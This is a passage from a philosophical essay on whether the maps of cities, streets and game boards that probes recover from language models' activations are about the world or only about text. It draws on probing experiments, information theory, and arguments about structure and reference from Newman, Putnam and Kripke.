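If the model makes errors because it loses track of its position, restoring that position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction after every move, and the share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement confirms that the map is usable and that lost position causes many of the errors, though more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

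### What remains of the criticism

Vafa and colleagues were right about the models trained on shortest routes. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to these two models, they could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. The linear probe for streets scored 23.5% and 12.2%. Both models do represent the direction to the destination in a usable form, which may largely explain how the better one finds shortest routes with such a poor map.

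The shortest-route model also shows that a probe can be misleading, because the directions that read the taxi's position more accurately were worse for changing what the model did. In a separate comparison, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for simple averages. But when Beckmann and colleagues used each method's directions to move the taxi, the probe's directions worked in 20.5% of cases and those from the averages worked in 35.5%.

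Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar split in small grid worlds. A model trained on random exploration developed a map-like code for position, while models trained to produce optimal routes still relied on the list of past directions. Training texts drawn from the same streets can therefore produce a good or a poor map, depending on which routes they contain. It is unclear whether natural text is more like random exploration or optimal routes.

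Part of the disagreement about the random-walk model is over what it means to recover a map. By Vafa and colleagues' definition, a model recovers the map only if it can generate all the valid routes and no others. The random-walk model still fails that test, whatever its activations contain. The failure matters to anyone who wants reliable directions, but it doesn't show that the map inside the model is incoherent.

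### What use adds

Evidence that a model uses a structure counters the suspicion that the researcher's probe supplied it. Beckmann and colleagues needed only labels for the intersections, without coordinates or a list of streets, to change where the model placed the taxi, and the model then chose a turn that was correct at the new position. The evidence is much weaker for models trained on natural text. Edits move dates in roughly the right order but also change other attributes. The main experiment on places used a small model, and improving the coordinates barely changed the model's answers.

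Use also matters to philosophers who hold that a structure in a system represents something only if the system exploits it. Williams (2025) applies this condition to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* But showing that a model uses a structure doesn't refute the input-function objection. Someone who thinks that a state computed from text is only more form can say the same about a state that produces more text. The taxi model receives tokens and returns tokens, and it would work the same way if Manhattan had never existed and someone had invented the rides.

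The experiment does show that the map doesn't come from the prompt. After the edit, the model takes a street that its prompt never mentioned, which it can only have learned about from the 91 million rides.

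## Whether the objection returns at the level of the corpus

The taxi model's map came from its corpus, not its prompt. But someone who holds the input-function objection can apply it to the corpus instead, because the corpus is also text, which the model received before the prompt.

In their note on world models, Li and colleagues come close to making this objection. They point out that simple projections of co-occurrence counts already contain rough linear models of many things, from social structures to geography. If a network's data consist of such counts, its representation of geography may not be learned, because it was "in the data from the beginning". They say it would take more work to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's map was learned. But they are asking a narrower question than the objection does, which is whether the network did anything difficult. A map that is easy to find can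 still represent real places.

With the corpus in place of the prompt, the objection runs:

1. The corpus and the training procedure determine a model's weights, and so its activations for any prompt.
2. Whatever is only a function of the corpus is the form of the corpus in another encoding.
3. A system that holds only form, however encoded, has no contact with a world.
4. So recovering a city's location from the model's activations shows no contact with a world.

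Premise 1 is true if the training procedure includes the random seed. But it is weaker than the matching premise about Othello, where the list of moves determines both the activations and the board. The corpus determines the activations but not the location of Lima, which does not depend on what anyone writes.

Whether this difference matters depends on what "only a function of" means. It could mean that training computes the activation from the corpus, that what the activation encodes is nothing more than the corpus, that the activation holds no information beyond the corpus, or that it is about the corpus and not places. The argument works only if a single one of these meanings makes all the premises true.

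### Computed from the corpus

If the phrase means only that training computes the activation from the corpus, premise 2 covers every estimate that anyone has ever made from data. A coin with an unknown bias is the simplest case. Call a sequence of flips exchangeable if the probability of any run of flips depends on how many heads it contains and not on their order. Around 1930, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that in an infinite exchangeable sequence, a run of $n$ flips with $k$ heads has probability

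$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,d\mu(p),$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over possible biases. The flips behave exactly as if someone had drawn a bias $p$ from $\mu$ and then flipped a coin with that bias over and over. If $x_i$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then with probability 1 the bias is

$$p=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{n}.$$

A coin's hidden bias is a function of the infinite sequence of its outcomes. We still say that a statistician who estimates the bias has learned about the coin, and not only about the record of flips.

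A finite record gives only an estimate. According to *Connecting the Dots*, it takes at least 122 coin flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence. Models fine-tuned on single flips were not very accurate when asked for the bias. But the probabilities each model gave to the two values showed which coin it had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

Historians and economists estimate the locations of real cities in the same way. Assyrian merchants in what is now central Turkey left thousands of clay tablets from the nineteenth century BC, and some of the cities named in the tablets are lost. For *Trade, Merchants, and the Lost Cities of the Bronze Age* (2019), Barjamovic, Chaney and colleagues searched about 12,000 texts and found 198 tablets that record actual journeys or shipments. These tablets record 391 trips among 25 cities, 15 with known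 locations and 10 without. The researchers assumed that trade falls off with distance and looked for the coordinates of the lost cities that best fitted the numbers of trips. In the best fit, doubling the distance between two cities cuts the trips between them to about a quarter.

Five of the ten estimates came within about 70 km of a location that at least one of two historians had proposed, while the known cities are 223 km apart on average. Three other estimates were too uncertain to judge. The margin of error for Šuppiluliya was about 90,000 km, more than twice the circumference of the Earth, so the tablets hardly constrain its location. The agreement on the first five is weaker evidence than it looks, because the historians worked from the same tablets, and one of them, Gojko Barjamovic, compiled the travel data and is an author of the study.

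Each estimate is computed from the tablets, the 15 known locations and the assumption about trade. If that made the estimate mere form, nobody could learn where anything was from written records. So premise 2 is false on this reading.

This point is separate from whether the computation is impressive. Li and colleagues discuss a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that change over time. Under mild conditions, if $n$ numbers describe a system's state, then $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct that state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. A pendulum's state is an angle and a speed, so five readings would be enough. They conclude that a network that reconstructs the state from such readings may have done very little. That seems right, but if the readings come from a pendulum, the network has still reconstructed the state of that pendulum.

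### Nothing over and above the corpus

A board position in Othello-GPT's training data exists only as a consequence of the moves. A program generated the games, so there was no physical board that the lists of moves could have described wrongly. On a wooden board, a player can forget to turn over a disc, and the discs then no longer match the position that follows from the moves. So even in Othello, the objection is strongest for games that exist only as lists of moves.

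If every text in the corpus gave the wrong location for Lima, its actual location would not change. The same is true of the Bronze Age cities. Barjamovic and colleagues estimated that Hahhum lay high in the Taurus mountains, while the two historians placed it about 100 km away, on the Euphrates. An excavation could show that either or both estimates are wrong, regardless of the evidence in the tablets.

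On this reading, premise 2 is plausible. If a state is nothing more than some text, then a system that encodes the state has only encoded text. But a city's location is not such a state, so the argument fails for cities, although it succeeds for Othello-GPT's boards.

Whether a coin has a bias is more open to doubt than whether Lima has a location. De Finetti held that probabilities are degrees of belief. He regarded $p$ as a convenient way to describe someone's expectations about the flips, so the bias need not be a property of the coin. Others would point out that a bent coin has a shape, which one can measure without flipping it.

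A fictional world has no geography beyond what someone wrote and drew. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) showed that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predict the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. When they asked people to estimate the locations, those who had read Tolkien's texts gave very similar estimates to those who had memorized a map, but the co-occurrences predicted the readers' estimates better.

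In Tolkien's books, the town of Bree lies east of the Shire. If he had consistently put it to the west, it would lie to the west, because only the books determine where it is. Middle-earth is in this respect like a game board that exists only as a list of moves. Yet much the same methods can extract a layout from texts about Middle-earth as from texts about the United States.

Middle-earth's layout may satisfy the definition of a corpus-level structure. If it does, the objection is partly right, because a model could learn a layout from a whole corpus, and use it, when no such place exists. If a probe finds similar geometry for the cities of Peru and the towns of Middle-earth, then what makes only the Peruvian layout a map of a real place must lie outside the activations, presumably in how people came to write the texts.

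### No information beyond the corpus

The reading on which the activation holds no information beyond the corpus has a theorem behind it. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, such as a city's location, $D$ the corpus and $H$ the activation for the city's name. Suppose the model has no access to $W$ except through $D$. The data-processing inequality then states that

$$I(W;H)\le I(W;D).$$

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that $D$ and $H$ together provide about $W$ in two ways:

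$$I(W;D,H)=I(W;D)+I(W;H\mid D)=I(W;H)+I(W;D\mid H).$$

Anyone who has the whole corpus learns nothing more about the city from the activation, so $I(W;H\mid D)=0$. The last term cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. A random seed adds no information about the city's location, because it is independent of it.

Pimentel and colleagues used this inequality to compare a sentence with its activations, and suggested that probing for linguistic properties may in a certain sense not be well grounded. The inequality also holds for a corpus, but it only sets an upper limit on the information an activation can hold. A corpus contains a lot of information about where places are, because its writers had visited them, looked at maps or copied from people who had. An activation could hold all of it without violating the inequality. If information about the world counts as contact with it, premise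 3 is false, because a system that holds only an encoding of text can still have such contact. Bender and Koller came close to conceding this when they accepted that whatever the octopus learned would reflect the islanders' meanings.

The limit applies to the corpus as a whole, not to any single text. Suppose a town is equally likely to lie north or south of a river. Three travellers independently write down which side it is on, and each is right 80% of the time. One account carries 0.28 bits of information about the town, and the three together carry 0.59 bits. A model that keeps only the majority view holds 0.52 bits, so processing has lost some information, consistent with the inequality. But the majority is right 90% of the time, more often than any one traveller.

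The inequality does not apply to a probe's predictions, because the probe's training coordinates can add geography that the corpus lacks.

Shannon's measure of information, which the theorem relies on, also raises a difficulty. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists several properties of the measure that clash with intuitions about machine learning, including that data add no information. The measure takes the true probability distribution as given, and no number of examples can change that distribution. By that standard, there is no uncertainty about a city's fixed location, so no corpus could be informative about it. $I(W;D)$ makes sense only if $W$ describes the uncertainty of someone who does not yet know where the city is.

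Processing data cannot add Shannon information, a rule known as the data processing inequality, but it can make information easier to extract, as training did for the Othello board. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) notes that some generalizations of Shannon's measure do not obey this inequality. The objection that training cannot add anything to the corpus is therefore true of Shannon information but false of the information that a simple probe or a later layer can use.

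### Whether the writers did the inferring

Someone can accept that the corpus is informative and still object that people had already made every inference, and that the model only collects the results. Surveyors measured where Lima is, cartographers drew the maps, and journalists consulted them. The objection is obviously right about coordinates printed in an encyclopedia.

The objection may also hold for much of the geography in word vectors. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) wrote artificial corpora about invented maps of 20 cities. Each statement gave one city's position relative to another, either as near or far or by compass direction. Some corpora included every statement equally often, while others included statements about nearby cities more often, as newspapers probably do. Avery and colleagues then tried to recover the maps with four standard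 co-occurrence methods, including latent semantic analysis and GloVe, and scored how well the results matched the true map, with 1 as a perfect match.

When statements about nearby cities were more frequent, 23 of the 24 scores were between 0.67 and 1.00. When all statements were equally frequent, 22 of the 24 were below 0.5. The statements were the same in both cases and constrained the map equally. The standard methods relied on how often cities appeared together, and Avery and colleagues had made those frequencies depend on distance.

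They also tested a method that stores every statement separately and compares two cities by their relations to every other city. It recovered the maps accurately even when all statements were equally frequent, so it inferred the layout from the relations given in the corpus. Whether a method has to infer the layout therefore depends on both the corpus and what is being trained. Language models can use more than frequencies, but nobody has measured how much of their geography comes from combining statements and how much from frequencies that already varied with distance.

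Even where frequency explains the result, "inference" is often the wrong word for what the writers did. Barenholtz found that word vectors for places further east resemble those for words in British spelling. A journalist who writes "organising" in an article about Nairobi is not inferring anything about longitude. Barjamovic and colleagues mention an earlier study that located eight parishes in Oxfordshire from records of marriages between about 1600 and 1850. The people who kept those records wrote down who had married whom. They did not work out distances, but their records contain information about distance, as tree rings contain information about past weather.

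In other cases, no writer stated the result. No document about City 50337 named the city, and no merchant's tablet gave a latitude. But the researchers knew that City 50337 was Paris and calculated the distances from its coordinates, and Park's corpora of numbered cities also came from a map that Park already had. In both cases, the models recovered what the makers of the texts already knew. For the lost Bronze Age cities, by contrast, nobody alive knew the locations, although the merchants had known the roads. Somebody has known the location of nearly every place that a natural corpus mentions, so a successful probe on such places can't show that a model discovered anything new.

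But the objection does not follow even if the writers made every inference. A child who learns from an atlas that Lima is on the Pacific coast relies on surveyors' work and infers nothing, yet the child's belief is still about Lima. Who did the inferring affects how impressed we should be with the model, which is also what Li and colleagues were asking, but it does not settle what the model's activations are about.

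### Word statistics or places

On the last reading, the activation for "Lima" is about how people use the word "Lima", not about a city. This version of the objection is much harder to dismiss. If it is right, a probe that converts the activation into a latitude relies only on a correlation between how words are used and where places are.

One response is to check whether the activations contain more than simple word statistics. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a measure for this. Let $T$ be the property, $B$ a baseline such as static word vectors, and $R$ the activations. Let $H_{\mathcal V}$ be the lowest average prediction loss that any probe of a chosen type, such as linear, can reach. The usable information in the activations beyond the baseline is

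$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R).$$

Conditional probing measures how much a probe improves when it gets the activations as well as the word vectors. By this measure, part-of-speech information was accessible in deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

Barenholtz did not compute this quantity for places, but his R² scores give a rough version of it. For latitude, adding Llama-2-7B's activations to GloVe vectors raises R² by about 0.41, while adding GloVe vectors to the activations raises it by at most 0.01. The activations therefore contain nearly all the geographic information that a linear probe can get from GloVe.

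This rules out the idea that the activations merely re-encode GloVe vectors. It doesn't refute the claim that they are about words, because the extra 0.41 could come from richer word statistics. No baseline could refute it, because by premise 1 every activation is some statistic of the corpus, so beating one statistic only shows that the model computes another.

We learn more from items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbouring words suggest, and Barenholtz recommends testing them. Blumenau, for example, is a town in southern Brazil that German settlers founded, and it holds a large Oktoberfest. Texts about it must contain many words that usually go with Bavaria. If a model places such towns correctly, its activations follow what the texts state about a town and not just the words that appear near its name. But what texts state is still a fact about texts,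 and we can separate it from facts about the places themselves only where the texts are wrong.

A whole corpus can consistently misplace something. From the 1620s into the eighteenth century, many European maps showed California as an island. A model trained only on texts by people who relied on those maps would presumably encode a sea between California and the mainland in its activations. That encoding is a mistake if it represents California, but correct if it represents how people wrote about California. The activations are the same in either case, so probing them again would not tell us which they represent.

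Research on people shows why it would be hasty to treat a model's errors about geography as correct representations of its corpus. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) found that language statistics account for the specific distortions in where college-age adults think cities are, even when the adults estimate the positions on real maps. If a student marks Rome too far south and word statistics predict the error, she is still wrong about Rome, and nobody would credit her with a correct answer about word statistics. Likewise, a model's state is not about the corpus just because it reproduces the corpus's errors.

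An objector can reply that the student has other connections to Rome, or to other places, that a language model lacks. This may be right, but the objection now relies on a view about what connects a word or an activation to a thing, rather than on the point that the state is a function of text. Theories of reference differ on what that connection is.

An experiment could still provide some evidence. If the activation for "Lima" serves as a record of word use, editing it should affect answers about which words tend to appear near "Lima" at least as much as answers about flight times to Lima. If it serves as an estimate of a location, the answers about flight times should change to fit the new location, even for routes the corpus never mentions. The edits to the taxi model resemble this test, since the model's turns were correct at the new position. For natural text, the edits to dates and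 places were too blunt to distinguish the two roles. Even a clear result would not convince someone who thinks that using a state to produce more text can never connect it to a place.

### Two worlds with the same corpus

Two different worlds could produce the same corpus, which gives the objection some support. A model trained on that corpus with the same seed would have the same activations in both worlds, so no one could tell from the activations which world the texts came from.

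Karkada and colleagues provide a simple version of the objection, since co-occurrence that depends only on distance is the same for a map and for a shifted, rotated or mirrored copy. It doesn't determine the map's scale either. If the world were twice the size and associations fell off half as quickly with distance, writers would mention the same places together equally often.

The case also extends to ordinary texts, which contain more than co-occurrences. In a mirror image of the Earth, everything would be reversed, including the planet's rotation and the inhabitants' left and right hands. The inhabitants would call the direction of sunrise "east", as we do, and the hand most of them write with "right". They could write exactly the texts we write, so no amount of this text would be enough to tell their planet from ours.

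This limits what a corpus can fix, but the texts still rule out almost every arrangement of the cities, leaving a small family of layouts that differ in specific ways. A theory of reference might select one of these layouts because the texts came from only one of the planets. That theory would have to appeal to the history of the corpus, since the activations are the same in both cases.

Knowing where a few places are might seem to solve the problem. Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) presented this idea in *The Chinese Route Argument* as an answer to John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment about someone who handles Chinese symbols without understanding them. They applied latent semantic analysis to 86 megabytes of Chinese books on history, philosophy, fiction and other subjects, none of which set out to describe where the cities are. The layout they recovered for 48 cities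 correlated at 0.57 with the real map, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairings. For 50 Middle Eastern cities in Arabic texts, the correlation was 0.53.

Louwerse and colleagues accept that at least one symbol must be grounded, meaning connected to the world by something other than symbols, and that their estimates are only relative. But they suggest that a reader who knows where Ürümqi is, and that the other names are Chinese cities, can work out where the others are on a map of China. Without other clues, however, the reader would need to know the locations of three cities that are not in a line. They did not face this problem in their own comparison, because they used the true coordinates of all the cities to line up the two maps.

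A small amount of outside information can help a lot, but no amount of text about relative positions can replace it. Sceptics and defenders of language models can agree on this, but they disagree about whether the people who wrote the corpus already supplied the missing connection between names and places by using "Lima" to refer to the city.

### The whole corpus in the prompt

Suppose a model has learned to read English from texts that mention no places, and someone puts a whole corpus of geography into its prompt. No real prompt is long enough to hold a large model's training data, but that is only a practical limit. If the model works out a map from those texts, the map is a prompt-level state, like the board in Othello.

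If a state had no connection to the world just because the prompt determined it, this map would have no connection to Peru, while a map that the same model learned by training on the same texts might have one. That would be very strange, because both maps come from the same texts, written by the same people.

The contrast between prompt and corpus therefore can't answer the objection, even though it made cities look like a better case than board games. A ship's log shows this more simply. If a prompt gives a starting point and a record of speeds and headings, it determines an estimate of the ship's position, just as a list of moves determines a board. That estimate is a prompt-level state, but no log can settle where the ship actually is, because an unrecorded current may have carried it elsewhere. Cities and ships differ from the boards in Othello-GPT's data because text about them can be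 wrong, whether the model encounters that text in training or in the prompt.

The evidence from language models therefore answers only part of the objection. Recovering Lima's latitude from its name alone refutes the claim that a recovered state is always a re-encoding of the prompt. The claim that everything a model learns from text is only form also fails, if "only" means that training computed it from text, that there is nothing to it beyond text, or that it carries no information about anything else. But if the claim is that the activation is about words, calling the activation a function of the corpus neither supports nor refutes that claim. A more accurate probe would not refute it either, because a probe on a model of Middle-earth could be just as accurate.

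## What would make the structure about the Earth

If a language model's activations contain a layout of cities that matches the Earth's, something must still make it a layout of the Earth and not of anything else that happens to match. Bender and Koller's octopus provides a simple case. Suppose islander A likes to describe her walks, which take 30 minutes from her camp to the spring, 40 from the spring to the cliff and 50 from the cliff back to the camp. Once she has mentioned a few dozen places, the octopus can use multidimensional scaling to work out a good map of her paths from the walking times. When she proposes a new route, it replies with the correct walking time.

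The octopus has never seen an island, doesn't know which one it has mapped, and may not even realize that the numbers are walking times. Three rocks on the seabed, 30, 40 and 50 metres apart, would fit the same triangle. But someone led blindfolded around a town could draw an accurate map of its streets without knowing which town it was, and it would still be a map of that town. So the octopus's map could be a map of A's island even though the octopus can't identify the island. Whether it is depends on what, besides a matching layout, makes one thing a map of another.

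### Any four things can form a rectangle

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that structure is all we can know about the physical world beyond our own perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about that world.

Two sets have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds between two members of one set exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people.

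Any set with the right number of members can have any structure. For example, we can pair the four towns P, Q, R and S, at the corners of a 3 by 4 km rectangle, with a spoon, the Moon, Napoleon and the number seven. We then define the "gap" between two of these things as the distance in kilometres between their partner towns. The gap between the spoon and the Moon is 3, the gap between the spoon and Napoleon is 5, and the four things have exactly the structure of the towns. So if the octopus knows only that some relation among some things has the layout it worked out, all it knows is how many things there must be.

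Newman considered the objection that the gap is not a real relation because we made it up from a list of pairs. He gave an example with four objects, named a, α, β and γ. Suppose the required structure links a to each of the other three and links no other pair. We could list the three pairs, but the relation of having names from different alphabets gives the same structure and is more than a list. This relation is real but trivial, so we would still need a way to tell important relations from trivial ones. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the unperceived world. He concluded that we can know more than the number of things only if we directly grasp at least one relation, such as events happening near each other in space and time.

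Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that the charge of triviality does not show that claims about structure are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we replace every non-logical term in a theory with "some thing" or "some relation", which leaves only a claim about how many things there are. On the second, our knowledge singles out one structure, so we know how things are related but not which things they are.

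Lutz's second reading seems a fair description of the mapping octopus, and it suggests where a large layout helps. Many sets of three places are 3, 4 and 5 km apart, but thousands of places with the same distances between them as the Earth's cities presumably exist only on Earth. The layout can't establish that the relation in it is distance over the ground, but if something else did, the layout would largely determine which places are in it.

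### Shuffling the cities

Newman's objects start out without names. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that names don't help if all we have to go on is which sentences are true.

The sentence "Oslo is north of Lima" can stay true even if its names refer to different cities, as long as "north of" changes meaning too. If "Lima" referred to Oslo, "Oslo" to Cairo and "Cairo" to Lima, the sentence would be false with the usual meaning of "north of", because Cairo is not north of Oslo. But we can reinterpret "north of" so that it holds between two cities whenever it usually holds between the cities that originally had their names. Cairo now has Oslo's name and Oslo has Lima's, so the sentence is true again because Oslo is north of Lima.

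In general, let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the things in the world, so that the name of $a$ now refers to $\pi(a)$. For each relation $R$, define a new relation $R'$ by

$$R'(\pi(a),\pi(b)) \iff R(a,b).$$

We could reassign the names of cities so that "Lima" refers to Oslo, and reinterpret each relation word so that it holds between the new referents exactly when it held between the old ones. All the true sentences would stay true and all the false ones would stay false, so even a corpus of every true sentence about cities would not by itself determine that "Lima" refers to Lima. The same reshuffling works on a model's activations, since we can let the activation for "Lima" stand for Oslo and reinterpret the distances between activations to match.

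The argument applies to people's sentences as much as to a model's. Since we clearly do refer to Lima, something besides true sentences must fix what we refer to. David Lewis proposed that some relations are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what our words mean. His proposal resembles the idea that some relations are more important than others, which Newman had rejected. Others say that our causal contact with Lima fixes the reference. Putnam replied that a theory of causal contact is just more sentences, and that we could reinterpret the word "causes" too. The usual answer is that the contact itself fixes the reference, however we describe it.

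### North, sunrise and printed coordinates

A might also write that the sun rises behind the cliff, and an encyclopedia gives Lima's position as 12° S, 77° W. Such words help a great deal if the reader already knows what some of them refer to. Anyone who can find the sun at dawn can orient the octopus's map. Latitude depends on the Earth's axis and longitude on a line through Greenwich, so a sailor with a sextant and a clock can use the coordinates to get to Lima.

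For a reader who has only text, however, "sunrise" is another word related to "east" and "morning", and Putnam can change what all three refer to together. The coordinates are two numbers next to a name and would fit a grid on any sphere. A text that explains which sphere and which starting line to use only adds more words. So these expressions also need to be interpreted. They rule out many layouts and reduce how much has to come from outside the text, but they don't supply the rest.

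The amount that has to come from outside text may be small. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds out of text characters and gave language models examples that matched the position of a special character to a word such as "left" or "northeast". The examples covered only some of the directions. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could apply the others correctly, even in rotated grids, but smaller models could not. The grids were themselves text, so the experiment didn't connect the words to anything outside text, but it suggests that a model that has learned how a set of words are related needs only a few examples to apply them all to something new. The octopus might likewise need someone to show it only the camp, the spring and the cliff before it could find everything else on its map.

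Showing a model a cliff is different from giving it another sentence about one, and researchers disagree over whether anything in a model's history can connect its structure to the Earth in the way that showing it the cliff would. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

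### A match that explains success

Matching structures are easy to find, so Williams counts a match only if the system exploits it. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams divides this condition into two parts.

For an internal structure to represent something, the system's processing has to respond to that structure. The shades of a person's neurons might happen to mirror some relation in their surroundings, but presumably no process in the brain responds to those shades. The match also has to explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies, so the patterns don't represent asteroids. For the same reason, a map of four towns doesn't represent a spoon, the Moon, Napoleon and the number seven.

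What counts as success depends on history. A frog will snap at any small black thing in the air, but the habit persisted because most of those things were food, so snapping at a pellet counts as a failure. For a language model, Williams looks at what training rewards. At first, that is only predicting the next token. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and most people hadn't heard. A model that completed "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would still predict text well, but it would be wrong about Poland. In later training, developers often have people rate answers for honesty or helpfulness, and by that standard "Warsaw" would be a failure.

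A model trained only to predict words might still use a match between its internal structure and real places to make its predictions. Or it might use a match with word statistics, and the match with real places might be a side effect. Williams proposes testing this in cases where the two differ. For instance, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". A researcher could shift a layer's activations towards the true relation between countries and capitals, or towards the statistical one, and see which improves the model's performance more.

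Chen and colleagues moved cities' activations towards or away from their true coordinates, which comes close to this but doesn't settle the question. Williams notes that they altered only the match with real places, and that they scored answers against the true country although training had rewarded the model for probable words. The taxi model is a clearer case. Beckmann and colleagues, citing Shea and Williams, suggest that it meets both conditions because it has a matching structure and exploits it. They base this on intersections and streets, not latitude and longitude.

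A difficulty for this account is that raters can reward only answers they believe. If people in 1700 who thought California was an island had rated a model's answers, they would have rewarded it for agreeing with them. The layout that explained its success would then have matched their maps better than it matched the coast. One can reply that raters are mostly right about where places are, and that this is because of where the places are. But this reply relies on a chain of people who connect the model to the coast, not only on structure.

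On this account, a layout fixed by the whole corpus helps but is not enough, because the model must also use the layout's match with the Earth. It does not matter whether the layout came from the corpus or the prompt. On present evidence, the Othello board meets the requirement of use better than a map of cities does, because the model's success at predicting legal moves more clearly depends on the board.

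### Names with a history

A more radical answer is that people can refer to something without having an accurate picture of it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his belief fits Gödel much better. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke, unlike the ants, refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

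This view owes much to the philosopher Saul Kripke and to earlier work by Putnam. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but referred to different liquids. Putnam also pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to experts who can.

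If reference depends on history, a reshuffled interpretation is wrong even though it keeps every sentence true, because it ignores how people came to use the names. This also explains why a map of Peru differs from an equally accurate map of Middle-earth, since the use of "Lima" goes back to a real city and the use of "Bree" to a novelist who made the place up. The code names in *Connecting the Dots* work similarly. When GPT-3.5 gave Istanbul as the hidden city, its answer was a mistake about Ankara, because the researchers had chosen that code to stand for Ankara.

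None of this depends on the model's layout. A model that put Lima in Norway could still refer to Lima, just as Luke refers to Peano. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even n-gram models, which choose each word by looking up what followed the last few words in their training text, can produce meaningful words. When such a model copies a name, a causal chain links the copy to the original, and they think this is enough for the copy to refer. An n-gram model has nothing like a map, so on this view corpus-level structure is irrelevant to whether "Lima" refers to Lima. The case for reference is still stronger for cities than for Othello-GPT's boards, but only because people have used the names for real cities, whereas the moves Othello-GPT was trained on were never about a physical board.

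Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to a speech community. Perhaps a speaker has to intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as others in the community do. A child can do this without thinking about reference, and ants can't, but it is hard to say whether a language model can. Lederman and Mahowald think that models are outside our speech community but that their words refer anyway.

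The theory also covers only words. Even if the word "Lima" in a model's answer refers to Lima, the activation that produced it may not represent where Lima is. A photocopier can reproduce the name without representing any location.

### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a vector of activations inside a model could be about something in the world without a person to interpret it, and they call this the vector grounding problem. Researchers use "grounding" to mean connecting a word to a sensory image, to other words, to a database entry, or to what the other person in a conversation takes it to mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these solves the problem, because each only connects one representation to another. A solution requires referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it is about.

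They agree that a matching layout doesn't by itself make the structure about the Earth, but think it can contribute if two further conditions hold. One is that the activation carries information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. A model trained on what people wrote about Lima adds another link to such a chain.

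The other condition is that evolution, learning or training has kept the activation because it carries this information. Without such a function, the activation would have no standard by which it could be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning for accuracy can provide the standard. If a fine-tuned model's layout puts Lima in Ecuador, it fails to do what fine-tuning kept it for.

They don't think richer data would remove the need for this. In a thought experiment, devices record everything that millions of people perceive and do, and a model trains to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would know far more about the world's structure than a language model does, but it would still learn from records of other people's contact with the world. They think the recordings differ from text only in degree.

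Without fine-tuning, the case that a model's activations are about something in particular is stronger for a game board than for a city. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training on prediction alone is most likely to ground a model's activations in formal domains such as board games. Tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves, so training favours activations that track it. Training on ordinary text rewards a model as much for predicting a false sentence about Lima as for predicting a true one.

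Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem is still unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects instead that referential grounding achieves little if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly make no claim about understanding, so this objection limits the significance of their conclusion without refuting it.

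A more specific problem for maps of cities is when they form. Probes recover locations from Pythia, which was trained only to predict text. If a chatbot has the same kind of map, the map probably formed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have kept it because it helped the chatbot give true answers, or may just not have changed it, and probing can't distinguish these cases. So corpus-level structure helps on this view, but the probing studies don't show that the other conditions hold.

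### Meaning without reference

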